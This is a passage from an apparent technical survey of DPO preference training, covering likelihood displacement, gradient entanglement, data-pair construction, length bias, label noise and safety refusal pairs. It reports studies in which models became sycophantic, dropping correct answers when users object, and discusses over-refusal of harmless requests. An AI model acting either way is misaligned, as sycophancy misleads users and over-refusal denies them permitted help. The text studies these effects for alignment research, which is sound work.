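The largest fall, from 0.99 to 0.03, was harmless because Llama had only switched to another spelling of the same word. Its vocabulary has separate tokens for "Yes", "yes" and the same words after a space. Training was harmful when the two words in the pair meant nearly the same thing. For example, two models trained to say "No" rather than "Never" became more likely to say "Yes". Results were similar without the fine-tuning stage and with IPO instead of DPO.

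### How "Yes" can gain

A language model encodes the prompt and the text so far as a hidden embedding h. Every token in the vocabulary has a vector, and the token's raw score is the inner product of that vector with h. When the chosen and rejected responses are each a single token, DPO moves h in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Other tokens' scores rise or fall depending on how closely their vectors align with this difference.

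Suppose each vector has two numbers, which roughly represent negation and how natural a word is as a short reply. h starts at (0.5, 2). The difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never" is (−1, 1), and adding half of this difference to h gives (0, 2.5).

| Word | Vector | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 1) | 3 | 0.74 | 2.5 | 0.48 |
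| Never | (3, 0) | 1.5 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | 1 | 0.10 | 2.5 | 0.48 |

Both words in the pair express negation, but "Never" expresses it more strongly, so subtracting its vector from the other word's gives a direction that points away from negation and toward "Yes".

The example holds the token vectors fixed. Real training changes them as well, and that part of the update always favours the chosen token. Razin and colleagues prove that if only the token vectors change and h stays fixed, the chosen token cannot lose probability. When both change, the downward push on the chosen token grows with

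W_c · W_r + Σ π(z) · W_z · (W_c − W_r),

where W_c and W_r are the vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens and the sum runs over all other tokens z. The first term measures how similar the two tokens are. The second measures how far the other tokens, weighted by their probability, line up with the difference.

### A similarity score for whole responses

In responses of many tokens, the hidden embeddings along the way matter too. Let H_c be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and H_r the same sum for the rejected response. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

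CHES = H_c · H_r − ‖H_c‖².

If H_c is (3, 1), the score is 14 − 10 = 4 when H_r is (4, 2) and 3 − 10 = −7 when H_r is (0, 3). A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. The exact theorem gives each pair of embeddings its own coefficient. The score sets every coefficient to 1, because most of them were positive in practice. Computing the score takes one pass of the model over the data and no training.

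To test the prediction, Razin and colleagues sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The likelihood of the chosen responses rose in the groups with the lowest scores, and it fell further as the scores increased, without exception. Two other measures of similarity, edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other) and the inner product of the two final embeddings, did not predict the falls.

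The score is biased towards long rejected responses. Nearly all hidden embeddings in current models have positive inner products with one another, so each extra token in the rejected response tends to raise the score. To filter data, Razin and colleagues therefore divide the first term by the product of the two responses' lengths and the second by the square of the chosen response's length.

### Training a model to refuse, and getting the opposite

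The same group then tried DPO in a practical setting, using two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model chose the better one.

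On the training prompts, DPO on these pairs lowered Llama's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. Safety training often makes models somewhat less helpful, but here it made them worse at refusing, which was its only goal.

In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. Such a pair is like a preference for "No" over "Never". The loss lowers the probability of the slightly worse refusal, and part of that probability goes to compliant answers. Pairs of two refusals and pairs of two compliant answers had the highest CHES scores, and training on either kind alone also lowered the refusal rate.

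Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores made the refusal rate rise instead of fall. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but with more than that the refusal rate fell again. This filtering therefore discards at least 85% of the data. The alternative is to collect pairs whose responses differ more. DPO on human-labelled responses from a varied set of models caused no displacement.

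### Gradient entanglement

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, explain the fall without reference to embeddings. Let g_c be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, the direction in which a change of the network's weights raises it fastest, and g_r the same for the rejected response. One small DPO step changes the two log-probabilities by about

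chosen: C · (‖g_c‖² − g_c · g_r),

rejected: C · (g_c · g_r − ‖g_r‖²),

where C is positive and depends on the learning rate, β and how well the pair is already ordered. The inner product g_c · g_r appears in both lines, and Yuan and colleagues call this coupling gradient entanglement. With C = 1, there are three possible outcomes.

| ‖g_c‖² | ‖g_r‖² | g_c · g_r | Change in chosen | Change in rejected |
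|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 2 | +2 | −7 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 |

The gap widens in every row, so the loss falls. In the last row, the rejected response also becomes more likely, which is a separate problem if that response is dangerous.

Yuan and colleagues often found the larger gradient on the rejected response, which leads to the middle row of the table. One reason is that the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its raw score is 1 minus its probability, or 0.1 for a token at 0.9 and 0.99 for a token at 0.01. Unlikely text therefore gets a larger gradient, and DPO keeps making the rejected text less likely. The weight in the DPO gradient offsets this only slowly. With β = 0.1, it has only fallen from 0.5 to 0.27 when the log-ratios differ by 10. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that take both images and text,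 likewise traces the failure to rejected responses that are already easy to tell apart but still get too large a gradient.

Shared wording makes the inner product larger. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 to label the sentiment of tweets, using the right label as the chosen response and the wrong one as the rejected response. When the responses were just "Positive." and "Negative.", the chosen one became more likely. When both continued with "sentiment", it became less likely, and with "sentiment based on my judgement" its probability fell further. Suppose a word in the shared ending has a probability of 0.8 after the right label and 0.7 after the wrong one. The chosen response raises the word's score by 0.2, and the rejected response lowers it by 0.3. Because the model treats the two contexts much alike, the word becomes less likely in both.

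The update can also raise the probability of responses that resemble the chosen one. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a one-step test in which training on one pair made answers similar in meaning to the chosen response more likely and barely affected the probability of an independently written one.

### The squeezing effect

Neither of these accounts explains well where the probability goes in long responses. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, predict that it goes to whatever was already most likely under the model.

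Suppose four possible next words have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and a training step only pushes down the last. A step of size 1 lowers that word's raw score by 0.99 and raises each of the others by its own probability, so the most likely word's score rises most. The new probabilities are 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The rejected word's probability fell by less than 0.01, but the most likely word's rose by 0.10, and nearly all of that came from the two middle words. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is strongest when the rejected word was already improbable and the model was already confident.

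Researchers tracked many kinds of response while training small Pythia and Qwen models with DPO. The chosen responses, the rejected ones and rephrasings of both all became less likely. To see where the probability went, the researchers took the model's most likely word at each position of the chosen response. The average log-probability of these sequences rose from −113 to −63. The most likely words need not form a good answer, and a model that assigns them very high probability may start repeating itself. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), squeezing also gets worse late in training, because the rejected responses are by then very unlikely.

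As a counterintuitive remedy, Ren and Sutherland first fine-tuned the model to imitate the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones, so that DPO would no longer be lowering the probability of already improbable text. Before DPO, this model won 47% of comparisons with one fine-tuned in the usual way. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. The other responses lost probability more slowly, as the theory predicts.

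### Which explanation fits

Entanglement and the embedding analysis are largely the same theory. Both start from the quantity ‖g_c‖² − g_c · g_r, and CHES is that expression with its sign reversed and summed hidden embeddings in place of gradients. Yuan and colleagues prove that when responses are one word long and the hidden embeddings are fixed, the chosen word must become more likely. Razin and colleagues reach the same conclusion under that assumption. Llama's probability for "Yes" fell to 0.03 because training also changed the hidden embeddings.

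Squeezing explains these experiments less well. When DPO pushes the chosen word up and the rejected word down in the same prediction, the effects on all other words cancel. Razin and colleagues show that the chosen response therefore cannot lose probability in the setting where Ren and Sutherland prove the squeezing effect. In longer responses, the cancellation may not be exact, because the model predicts later words from different contexts once the two responses diverge. Squeezing may then determine where much of the probability ends up.

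Squeezing should be weaker when a model is trained on responses it wrote itself (on-policy data), because those responses are relatively probable. This would help to explain why on-policy DPO often works better. But the refusal experiment used on-policy responses and still went badly wrong. The similarity of the responses seems to have mattered more in that case than their probability.

*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises a broader argument that DPO must always lower the chosen response's probability. Over responses drawn from the reference model, the average of log [π/π_ref] is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive. If developers have fine-tuned the reference model until its outputs follow the same distribution as the chosen responses, any movement away from that distribution therefore lowers the chosen responses' average log-probability.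 In practice, the fall is common but not inevitable. Chosen responses are usually a selection, not a fair sample of what the reference model writes, and their probability rose in the groups with low CHES scores.

### Rebalancing the two pushes

Most remedies give the chosen response more weight relative to the rejected one. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, work out how much more it needs. Let d_c and d_r be the weights that a loss places on the two gradients. In DPO they are equal. If ρ is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, and positive as it usually is, a small step raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one when

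ρ · ‖g_r‖ / ‖g_c‖ < d_c / d_r < (1/ρ) · ‖g_r‖ / ‖g_c‖.

They call this range the disentanglement band. In the middle row of the entanglement table, the gradients have lengths 2 and 3 and a cosine of 0.83, so the band runs from 1.25 to 1.8.

| d_c / d_r | Change in chosen | Change in rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −1 | −4 |
| 1.5 | +1 | −1.5 |
| 2 | +3 | +1 |

The oldest remedy adds an imitation term, −λ log π(y_c | x), to the preference loss, as CPO and SLiC-HF do. This increases d_c. When Yuan and colleagues trained models on summaries of Reddit posts, every loss with such a term raised the probability of the chosen summaries, while DPO lowered it. In the refusal experiment the term prevented the fall, though filtering by CHES raised the refusal rate more. Too large a term overshoots the band, and in the 2026 tests CPO sometimes made both responses more likely. (NCA and MIO also act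 on the chosen response's own level.)

DPO-Positive, which Arka Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty only when it is needed. With ρ(y) now standing for the log-ratio of policy to reference model, as in the table of DPO variants, the loss is

L = −log σ( β ρ(y_c) − β ρ(y_r) − λ · max(0, −ρ(y_c)) ).

Suppose both responses have lost probability, with log-ratios of −2 for the chosen response and −6 for the rejected one. At β = 0.1, DPO has a margin of 0.4 and a loss of 0.51. With λ = 0.5, the penalty is 1, so the margin falls to −0.6 and the loss rises to 1.04. Training can reduce this loss by making the chosen response more likely. Once that response is at least as likely as it was under the reference model, the penalty is zero and the loss is the same as in ordinary DPO. Yuan and colleagues saw the probability of chosen responses rise steadily with this method too.

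*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the weight of the rejected response by multiplying its implicit reward by a factor f below 1, much as Hejna and colleagues did for clips of behaviour. In the example, with f = 0.7, the chosen response changes by +0.5 instead of −1, but the gap grows by 1.8 instead of 3. The same trade-off occurs whenever the gradients point in similar directions, as they did for 71% of the UltraFeedback test pairs with a Llama 3 model. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping f close to 1, which reduces the gap only slightly. They report better results than DPO on MT-Bench and in direct comparisons.

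A fixed factor cannot suit every pair, since the band depends on gradients that change during training. Chen and colleagues' reward calibration measures the lengths of the gradients during training and rescales the two pushes so that d_c/d_r equals ‖g_r‖/‖g_c‖, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale. Yuan and colleagues had suggested the same ratio in 2024. To save time, reward calibration uses only the gradients of the output layer or the last trainable layers, and smooths them over recent steps. It can be added to most preference losses, and it lengthened the training of a 7-billion-parameter model from 11 hours to 11.4.

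On Mistral-7B, calibration raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4. It raised the average for direct density ratio optimization, the unstable method that Takahashi and colleagues set out to replace, from 16.5 to 36.3. These gains are large because the uncalibrated runs had plainly failed. DPO's 22.7% on the multiple-choice test ARC is about what guessing would give. SimPO scored 36.4 both with and without calibration. On Qwen2.5-7B, DPO improved from 44.8 to 45.3, and the changes for the other losses ranged from −0.05 to +1.33. Calibration appears to help mainly when training would otherwise go badly.

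*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) changes the optimiser instead. According to its analysis, the push on rejected responses grows fastest in directions where the loss curves sharply. Sharpness-aware minimisation, an existing training method that favours flatter regions of the loss, reduces this growth.

Reweighting cannot fix every pair, and some pairs have to be replaced with different data. As the cosine approaches 1, the band shrinks to a single point, and hardly any choice of weights will make one response more likely and the other less likely. Yang and colleagues found such pairs in UltraFeedback. In one, the chosen answer says that "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler", and the rejected answer leaves out "the protagonist". In another, both answers are "Female.", so the two gradients cancel and the model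 learns nothing from the pair.

### When displacement is harmless

A chosen response is only the better of two, so a developer may not want the model to produce it more often. If both responses came from an early version of the model, a third may be better than either. The same is true when a strong model trains on pairs from weaker ones, as in the experiments of Geng and colleagues. In that case, a fall in the probability of the chosen response would not be a problem.

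Open-ended questions also have many good answers, so the probability one good answer loses can easily go to another. Razin and colleagues take DPO's success in general instruction following as a sign that displacement there is often benign. Displacement is more likely to do harm in mathematics and programming, where few responses are correct and almost any probability a correct solution loses goes to a wrong one. It is also important to keep the chosen response likely when it is a refusal, or when it comes from a stronger model that the developer wants to imitate.

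The size of the drop in the preferred answer's probability is a poor guide to the harm. Llama's probability of answering "Yes" fell by 0.96, yet the model still agreed with the statement. Gemma's probability of answering "No" fell by only 0.21, but some of that probability went to "yes". Developers can detect displacement by tracking the log-probability of the chosen responses, but they have to read newly generated answers to find out what replaced those responses.

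## Choosing the good and the bad example

Llama became less willing to refuse because most of its training pairs contrasted one refusal with another. Preference training teaches a model whatever consistently separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones, whether or not the developers intended it. Developers build pairs in several ways, each of which can introduce unintended differences.

### Human and AI judges

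Human judgements are expensive. *Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) quotes a price of $3,000 for 10,000 judged examples. People also disagree, as the InstructGPT labelers did on about 27% of comparisons.

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used a language model to judge which of two replies was more harmless. They wrote 16 principles about harmlessness. For each comparison, the model read a conversation, two possible replies and one principle drawn at random, and answered a multiple-choice question about which reply fitted the principle better. Its probabilities for the two options became the label, so 0.7 to 0.3 counted as a mild preference. When the model reasoned in writing first, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so the researchers limited them to between 0.4 and 0.6. People still compared replies for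 helpfulness. A preference model trained on both kinds of label then provided the reward for reinforcement learning.

An AI judge is least reliable when the two replies are alike, which is common when one model writes both from the same prompt. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a user wants to spread an insult about someone and both replies help with this. The judge, LLaMA-7B, still gave one of them a 58% chance of being better. In about 60% of its comparisons, its preference was weaker than this.

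### Opposite prompts

Yang and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation (RLCD), makes the two replies different from the start by turning each conversation into two prompts. The positive prompt includes a short note that the assistant's reply is harmless, and the negative prompt includes a note that it is harmful. The model answers both, and the reply to the positive prompt automatically becomes the chosen response. The remaining steps are the same as in ordinary RLHF.

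The two prompts should differ as much as possible in the quality the developer wants and as little as possible in everything else. Yang and colleagues advise putting more effort into minimizing the other differences. If the positive prompt were also more formal, for instance, the preference model could learn to reward formality.

People compared the outputs of two LLaMA-7B models, one trained with RLCD and the other with AI labels. The two methods' scores in each comparison add up to 9, so 4.5 is a tie.

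| Model that produced the preference data | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Story outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 5.62 to 3.38 | 5.88 to 3.12 | 5.97 to 3.03 |
| LLaMA-30B | 4.71 to 4.29 | 4.51 to 4.49 | 4.76 to 4.24 |

RLCD's advantage nearly disappeared with the larger model, probably because that model was a better judge. RLCD also beat plain imitation of the positive replies on helpfulness, by 5.73 to 3.27 with data from the 7B model, but tied with it on harmlessness.

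The automatic labels can be wrong, and nobody checks them. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) points out that a model may misunderstand its instructions, or produce a poor reply to the positive prompt by chance. The paper proposes reusing the pair of opposite prompts to score the finished replies.

### Answers to a damaged picture

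For models that take images as input, Zhu and colleagues produce the rejected answer by distorting the image. They ask LLaVA-1.5 a question about an image and keep its answer as the chosen one. Then they distort the image, ask again and use the new answer as the rejected one. They discard pairs whose two answers are identical, which removed about half of 16,000 examples. They then train the model with DPO on the remaining pairs, using the original images. SimCLR treats two altered copies of an image as a positive pair, whereas here the alteration creates the negative.

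On MM-Vet, a test of several visual skills, training with moderate noise raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 30.5 to 37.2, above the 35.4 of the 13-billion-parameter version without this training. Heavy noise gave 34.6 and mirror images gave 33.7. Moderate noise probably worked best because a mirrored picture often still leads to a correct answer, which training then wrongly makes less likely, while heavy noise produces mistakes that are too easy to recognise. Gains on other tests were smaller, and accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about scenes, fell from 62.0 to 60.7. The method also cannot detect when the answer to the undamaged picture is wrong.

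### The best and worst of several samples

Many developers now sample several answers to each prompt from the model, score them with a reward model or a judge, and pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes doing this with four answers per prompt for the Japanese LLM-jp-4 models.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that going from 5 samples to 200 often made the trained model worse, even though more samples should produce better pairs. They then chose seven points in the distribution of reward scores, including the maximum, the minimum and the mean, and trained on all 21 possible pairings. The best results usually came from a chosen answer two standard deviations above the mean and a rejected answer two below it. Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on this pairing won 48.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval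 2, about three points more than with the usual pairing of the best and worst answers. It won only 34.6% when both answers came from the top of the distribution, at two standard deviations and one above the mean.

The pairs with the very worst answers gave the lowest training loss, so Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting. Their practical recipe takes the best of all samples as the chosen answer and the worst of a random five as the rejected one. (For normally distributed scores, the worst of five is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so it is a rough stand-in for two.)

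Answers sampled from the model being trained are on-policy data. DPO can also learn from other models' answers, since its loss does not depend on where the answers came from, as *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes. *P²-DPO* (2026) argues that this fails when the reference model would almost never write the chosen answer, because the implicit reward becomes infinite and the gradient vanishes. But every pair starts with the same weight, and the implicit reward only becomes large after the policy has made the answer far more likely than it was at the start of training.

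A small share of on-policy data can help. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) raised a model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4 by making 10% of the data on-policy. When the chosen answers were poor, the same change raised the score only from 25.8 to 27.7.

### Rejected answers that are hard to reject

In image training, the most useful negatives are often those that the model scores almost as high as the positive. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, apply this to preference training with a method called MC-PO, which Chen and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in March 2026. Each prompt needs one chosen answer and several worse candidates. A training step works like this:

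1. Compute the implicit reward r̂ of every candidate under the current policy.
2. Give candidate i the probability e^(r̂_i) divided by the sum of these exponentials.
3. Draw one candidate with these probabilities and use it as the rejected answer in the DPO loss.

Since the implicit reward measures change from the reference model, a hard candidate is one that has gained probability compared with the others, even if it is still unlikely. At the first step, all the rewards are zero, so every candidate has the same chance of being chosen.

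Drawing rejected answers from the candidates in proportion to e^(r̂(x, y)) can be justified by treating training as fitting a probability model. In this model, an answer's probability is proportional to μ(y | x) · e^(r̂(x, y)), where μ is the distribution the candidates come from. As in Hinton's contrastive divergence, the rejected answers should then come from the fitted model itself. The sampling rule approximates this with one step of the random walk used in contrastive divergence.

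Chen and colleagues tested MC-PO on Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked answers per prompt. They used the top answer as the chosen one and left out the second-best, which might have been a false negative. With a Llama 3.1 model, MC-PO won 35.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 33.7% for DPO with random rejected answers. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, MC-PO won 63.8% and DPO 60.3%. The gains were larger with a Mistral model, but DPO's results there varied widely between runs. Always using the easiest candidate as the rejected answer did worst. MC-PO adds about 30% to training time.

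Using hard negatives seems to conflict with the finding that similar answers cause likelihood displacement. A test by Chen and colleagues helps distinguish hard negatives from answers that are only similar. They swapped two tokens in each chosen answer and used the result as the rejected answer. After DPO on these pairs, the Llama model won only 1.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. When the damaged copy was one of several candidates for the rejected answer, random selection gave a win rate of 23.6% and MC-PO gave 29.0%. Chen and colleagues call MC-PO robust to such noise, but the noise still lowered its win rate by about seven points.

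Nectar's answers come from different language models, so a candidate can score highly and still differ from the chosen answer in wording and content. When all the candidates came from the model being trained, they were less varied, and MC-PO gained less. A useful hard negative therefore seems to be an answer that the policy overrates and that is recognisably different from the chosen one. For this reason, MC-PO could be combined with CHES filtering, which removes pairs with similar hidden embeddings.

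### A small gap between weak answers

Strong models are expensive to run, and for some tasks there may be no stronger model to learn from. Geng and colleagues' delta learning hypothesis is that a model can learn from two weak answers if one is reliably better than the other. They tested this on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a fine-tuned model whose developers had already built preference data using much larger models, with GPT-4o as the judge. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took every chosen answer from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected answer from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, without a judge. Training on these pairs raised the model's average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data.

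They then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Results improved as the quality gap between the chosen and rejected answers grew, up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's scale of 1 to 5, and then levelled off. Better chosen answers also helped, but only until they were about as good as the trained model's own. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion one made the trained model worse. Training made both answers less likely, and since both were better than what the trained model could write, the trained model may have been unlearning good behaviour.

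Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier. Each classifier is a direction in space, and its strength is α, the cosine of the angle between its direction and the perfect classifier's. Suppose the student has α = 0.8, which makes it 80% accurate, and two teachers have α = 0.3 and α = 0.1, which makes them 60% and 53% accurate. Moving the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one gives a step with a component of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 in the perfect classifier's direction. The teachers' errors also move the student sideways, but in a space with many dimensions they are unlikely to line up with the student's own errors. If training stops in time, the student improves even though both teachers are weaker.

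### A better chosen answer

Pan and colleagues reached a different conclusion with the same starting model. They used a reward model to rank five answers to each prompt, then varied either the good or the bad answer in the pair while keeping the other fixed. The table shows the AlpacaEval 2 scores after training on prompts from UltraFeedback. The model scored 12.7 before training.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Score |
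|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |

Improving the chosen answer also widens the gap between it and the rejected answer, so Pan and colleagues tested the two effects separately. Improving the chosen answers while keeping the gap about the same added 7.1 to 8.7 points, but widening the gap with the same chosen answers added only 0.8 to 1.4.

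They also derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss when chosen and rejected answers are independent draws from distributions π_chosen and π_rejected:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · [π_chosen(y | x) / π_rejected(y | x)]^(1/β).

Pan and colleagues conclude that the policy should not become much better than the chosen answers. That follows if β = 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, because the formula then reduces to π_chosen. But at β = 0.1, if an answer is twice as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones, the formula multiplies its probability by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, before rescaling. The formula therefore allows a model to go well beyond its examples, as Llama did with its bold headings.

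Much of the disagreement concerns the range of gaps each group studied. The gaps between chosen and rejected answers in Pan and colleagues' data may already have been so large that widening them further helped little, as we would expect from the plateau Geng and colleagues found. Improving the chosen answers also helped most in open-ended conversation. Between the bottom and top rows of the table, accuracy on the mathematics test GSM8K rose only from 79.3 to 80.4. Even in conversation, strong chosen answers were not essential. Training on the pairs from the two small Qwen models gave a score of 36.1 on AlpacaEval 2, almost as high as with Pan and colleagues' best data, although it used more prompts.

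### Delta learning in a released model

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute used delta learning for the reasoning version of its open model. Training the model further to imitate worked solutions from Qwen3 32B made it worse, so the developers paired these solutions with ones from Qwen3 0.6B and trained with DPO. The 7-billion-parameter model improved from 57.6 to 62.7 on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition and from 67.8 to 75.1 on the programming test LiveCodeBench, but lost two points on the easier MATH test and on instruction following.

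*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also found that the idea works for reasoning. Pairs from two weak models improved an 8-billion-parameter model about as much as pairs of correct and incorrect solutions by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. Using a stronger model for the chosen solutions improved results in science and programming but hardly changed them in mathematics, the subject of the training data.

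### What else separates two models

If one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, any habit in which they differ predicts the label. Suppose the first uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, prove that a classifier that sees only this feature is right with probability

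½ + ½ · |0.8 − 0.3| = 0.75.

Formatting differences between the two models are a shortcut, like colour histograms in image training, and more data from the same two models does not reduce them. A classifier given only formatting features scored a randomly drawn chosen answer above a randomly drawn rejected one 83% of the time in one dataset and 100% of the time in another.

Curci and colleagues rewrote the answers in a preference dataset for a small OLMo 2 model, using a single pair of models for each new version. The original data, with answers from many models and an AI judge, raised the average score by 4.8 points, while the new versions lowered it by 0.1 on average. Drawing answers from nine models without a judge recovered part of the loss for three of four other models. By contrast, Geng and colleagues matched the original data's results with a single pair when training a larger OLMo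 2 model. The two groups used different models to write the answers and trained different models on them, and neither group isolated the cause of the disagreement.

A shared habit can be harmful even when no single answer reveals it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. For the 7-billion-parameter instruction-following version of Olmo 3, DPO raised this rate from 12% to 32%. Training only on the DPO pairs from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B raised it to 35%, while swapping the chosen and rejected answers lowered it to 0.6%. The larger Qwen model gives in 22.5 times as often as the smaller one, but the researchers found no pair in which a model gave in to a user. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples had little effect, so cleaning the data pair by pair is unlikely to fix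 this.

### Longer answers

Length is the easiest shortcut to measure. In Curci and colleagues' data, the chosen answer was longer in 82% of pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B, with a median difference of 510 characters. The share was 87% for two Gemma 2 models and 55% for the original data. Judges that prefer long answers add to the problem, and so does DPO, because it sums log-ratios over tokens.

Developers can correct for length in the data or in the loss. The LLM-jp-4 developers dropped every pair in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. Park and Ermon (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, subtract a penalty of α per token from the reward that the policy maximises. Repeating the DPO derivation with this penalty gives

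L = −log σ( r̂_c − r̂_r + α(|y_c| − |y_r|) ).

Suppose the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer, α is 0.01 and both implicit rewards are zero. The length term is 1, so the weight on the pair falls from 0.5 to 0.27. The policy learns less from the pair because length already explains part of the preference. If the chosen answer is shorter, the weight rises. Park and Ermon report win rates up to 20% better when they control for length.

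*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) instead gives less weight to the tokens by which the longer answer exceeds the shorter one. This made outputs 10–40% shorter while improving performance. SamPO, which Liu and colleagues describe in their survey, samples tokens from the longer answer so that both answers contribute equally. These corrections don't remove other shortcuts. Curci and colleagues averaged the implicit reward over tokens, but their single-pair data still gave poor results, even when the two models wrote answers of similar length.

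### Wrong labels

Training can still work when a fair number of labels are randomly wrong. Geng and colleagues' rule that the larger model's response is better agreed with GPT-4o on 80.5% of pairs, and relabelling the data with GPT-4o's choices only lowered the average score from 63.4 to 62.9. If 80.5% of labels are right and the errors are random, the wrong labels cancel an equal number of right ones, leaving 61% of the training signal that fully correct labels would give.

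Lee and colleagues slightly improved a model's mathematics by training it to prefer incorrect solutions to correct ones. They conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. But pairs with the opposite labels also helped, so part of the gain may not have depended on which solution was preferred.

Some losses allow for errors explicitly. Let m be the difference between the implicit rewards and ε the assumed share of wrong labels. Conservative DPO uses

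L = −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m).

With ε = 0.1, the loss is lowest at m = 2.2, where it is 0.33, and rises to 0.51 at m = 5. One wrong label therefore cannot keep pulling the answers apart. This loss is biased, however, because it also restrains the correctly labelled pairs. Sayak Ray Chowdhury and colleagues removed the bias in 2024 with robust DPO:

L = [ −(1 − ε) log σ(m) + ε log σ(−m) ] / (1 − 2ε).

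This loss, averaged over random label errors at rate ε, equals the ordinary DPO loss on the correct labels. But on any single pair it keeps falling without limit as m grows, so it lacks the stopping point that conservative DPO provides.

*Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's own likelihoods are a weak signal for finding wrong labels. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, the chosen and rejected answers mostly had nearly the same log-likelihood. The paper's method instead compares how much the prompt raises the probability of each answer, and requires the largest margin when this comparison contradicts the label. That helps if the model is wrong, but makes the mistake more harmful if the label is wrong.

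Both conservative and robust DPO assume that labeling errors are equally likely in every pair. A judge biased toward long answers errs in one direction, and collecting more pairs does not cancel these errors.

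## Safety training with contrasted examples

Safety preference pairs can bias a model towards refusal even when every label is correct. If every prompt in the data asks for something harmful, the refusal is always the preferred response, so the model can lower its loss by refusing everything.

### Two kinds of pair

Safety training needs two kinds of preference pair. For a harmful request, the chosen response refuses and the rejected one complies. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) represents each of these examples as a prompt, a safe response and a harmful response, the format DPO needs. For a harmless request, the chosen response helps and the rejected one refuses, which researchers call over-refusal. The most useful harmless requests are those that look dangerous, such as "How do I kill a process on my computer?"

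A simple model shows what goes wrong when training omits either harmful or harmless requests. Suppose the probability of refusing is σ(a + b·h), where h is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. The parameter a is the general tendency to refuse, and b is the additional tendency to refuse harmful requests. With a = −2 and b = 0, the model refuses 12% of all requests. Training it to refuse using only harmful requests raises a and b equally, because the score for those requests depends on their sum. At a = 0 and b = 2, the model refuses 88% of harmful requests but also half of the harmless ones. Adding harmless requests for which helping is preferred to refusing lowers a without changing b. Training on both kinds of request can therefore reach a = −2 and b = 4, where the model refuses 88% of harmful requests and 12% of harmless ones. Training on harmless requests alone would lower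 only a, so the model would also comply with harmful requests more often.

(Pairs of two refusals, which made Llama refuse less in the experiment of Razin and colleagues, belong to neither kind.)

### Helpful and harmless comparisons

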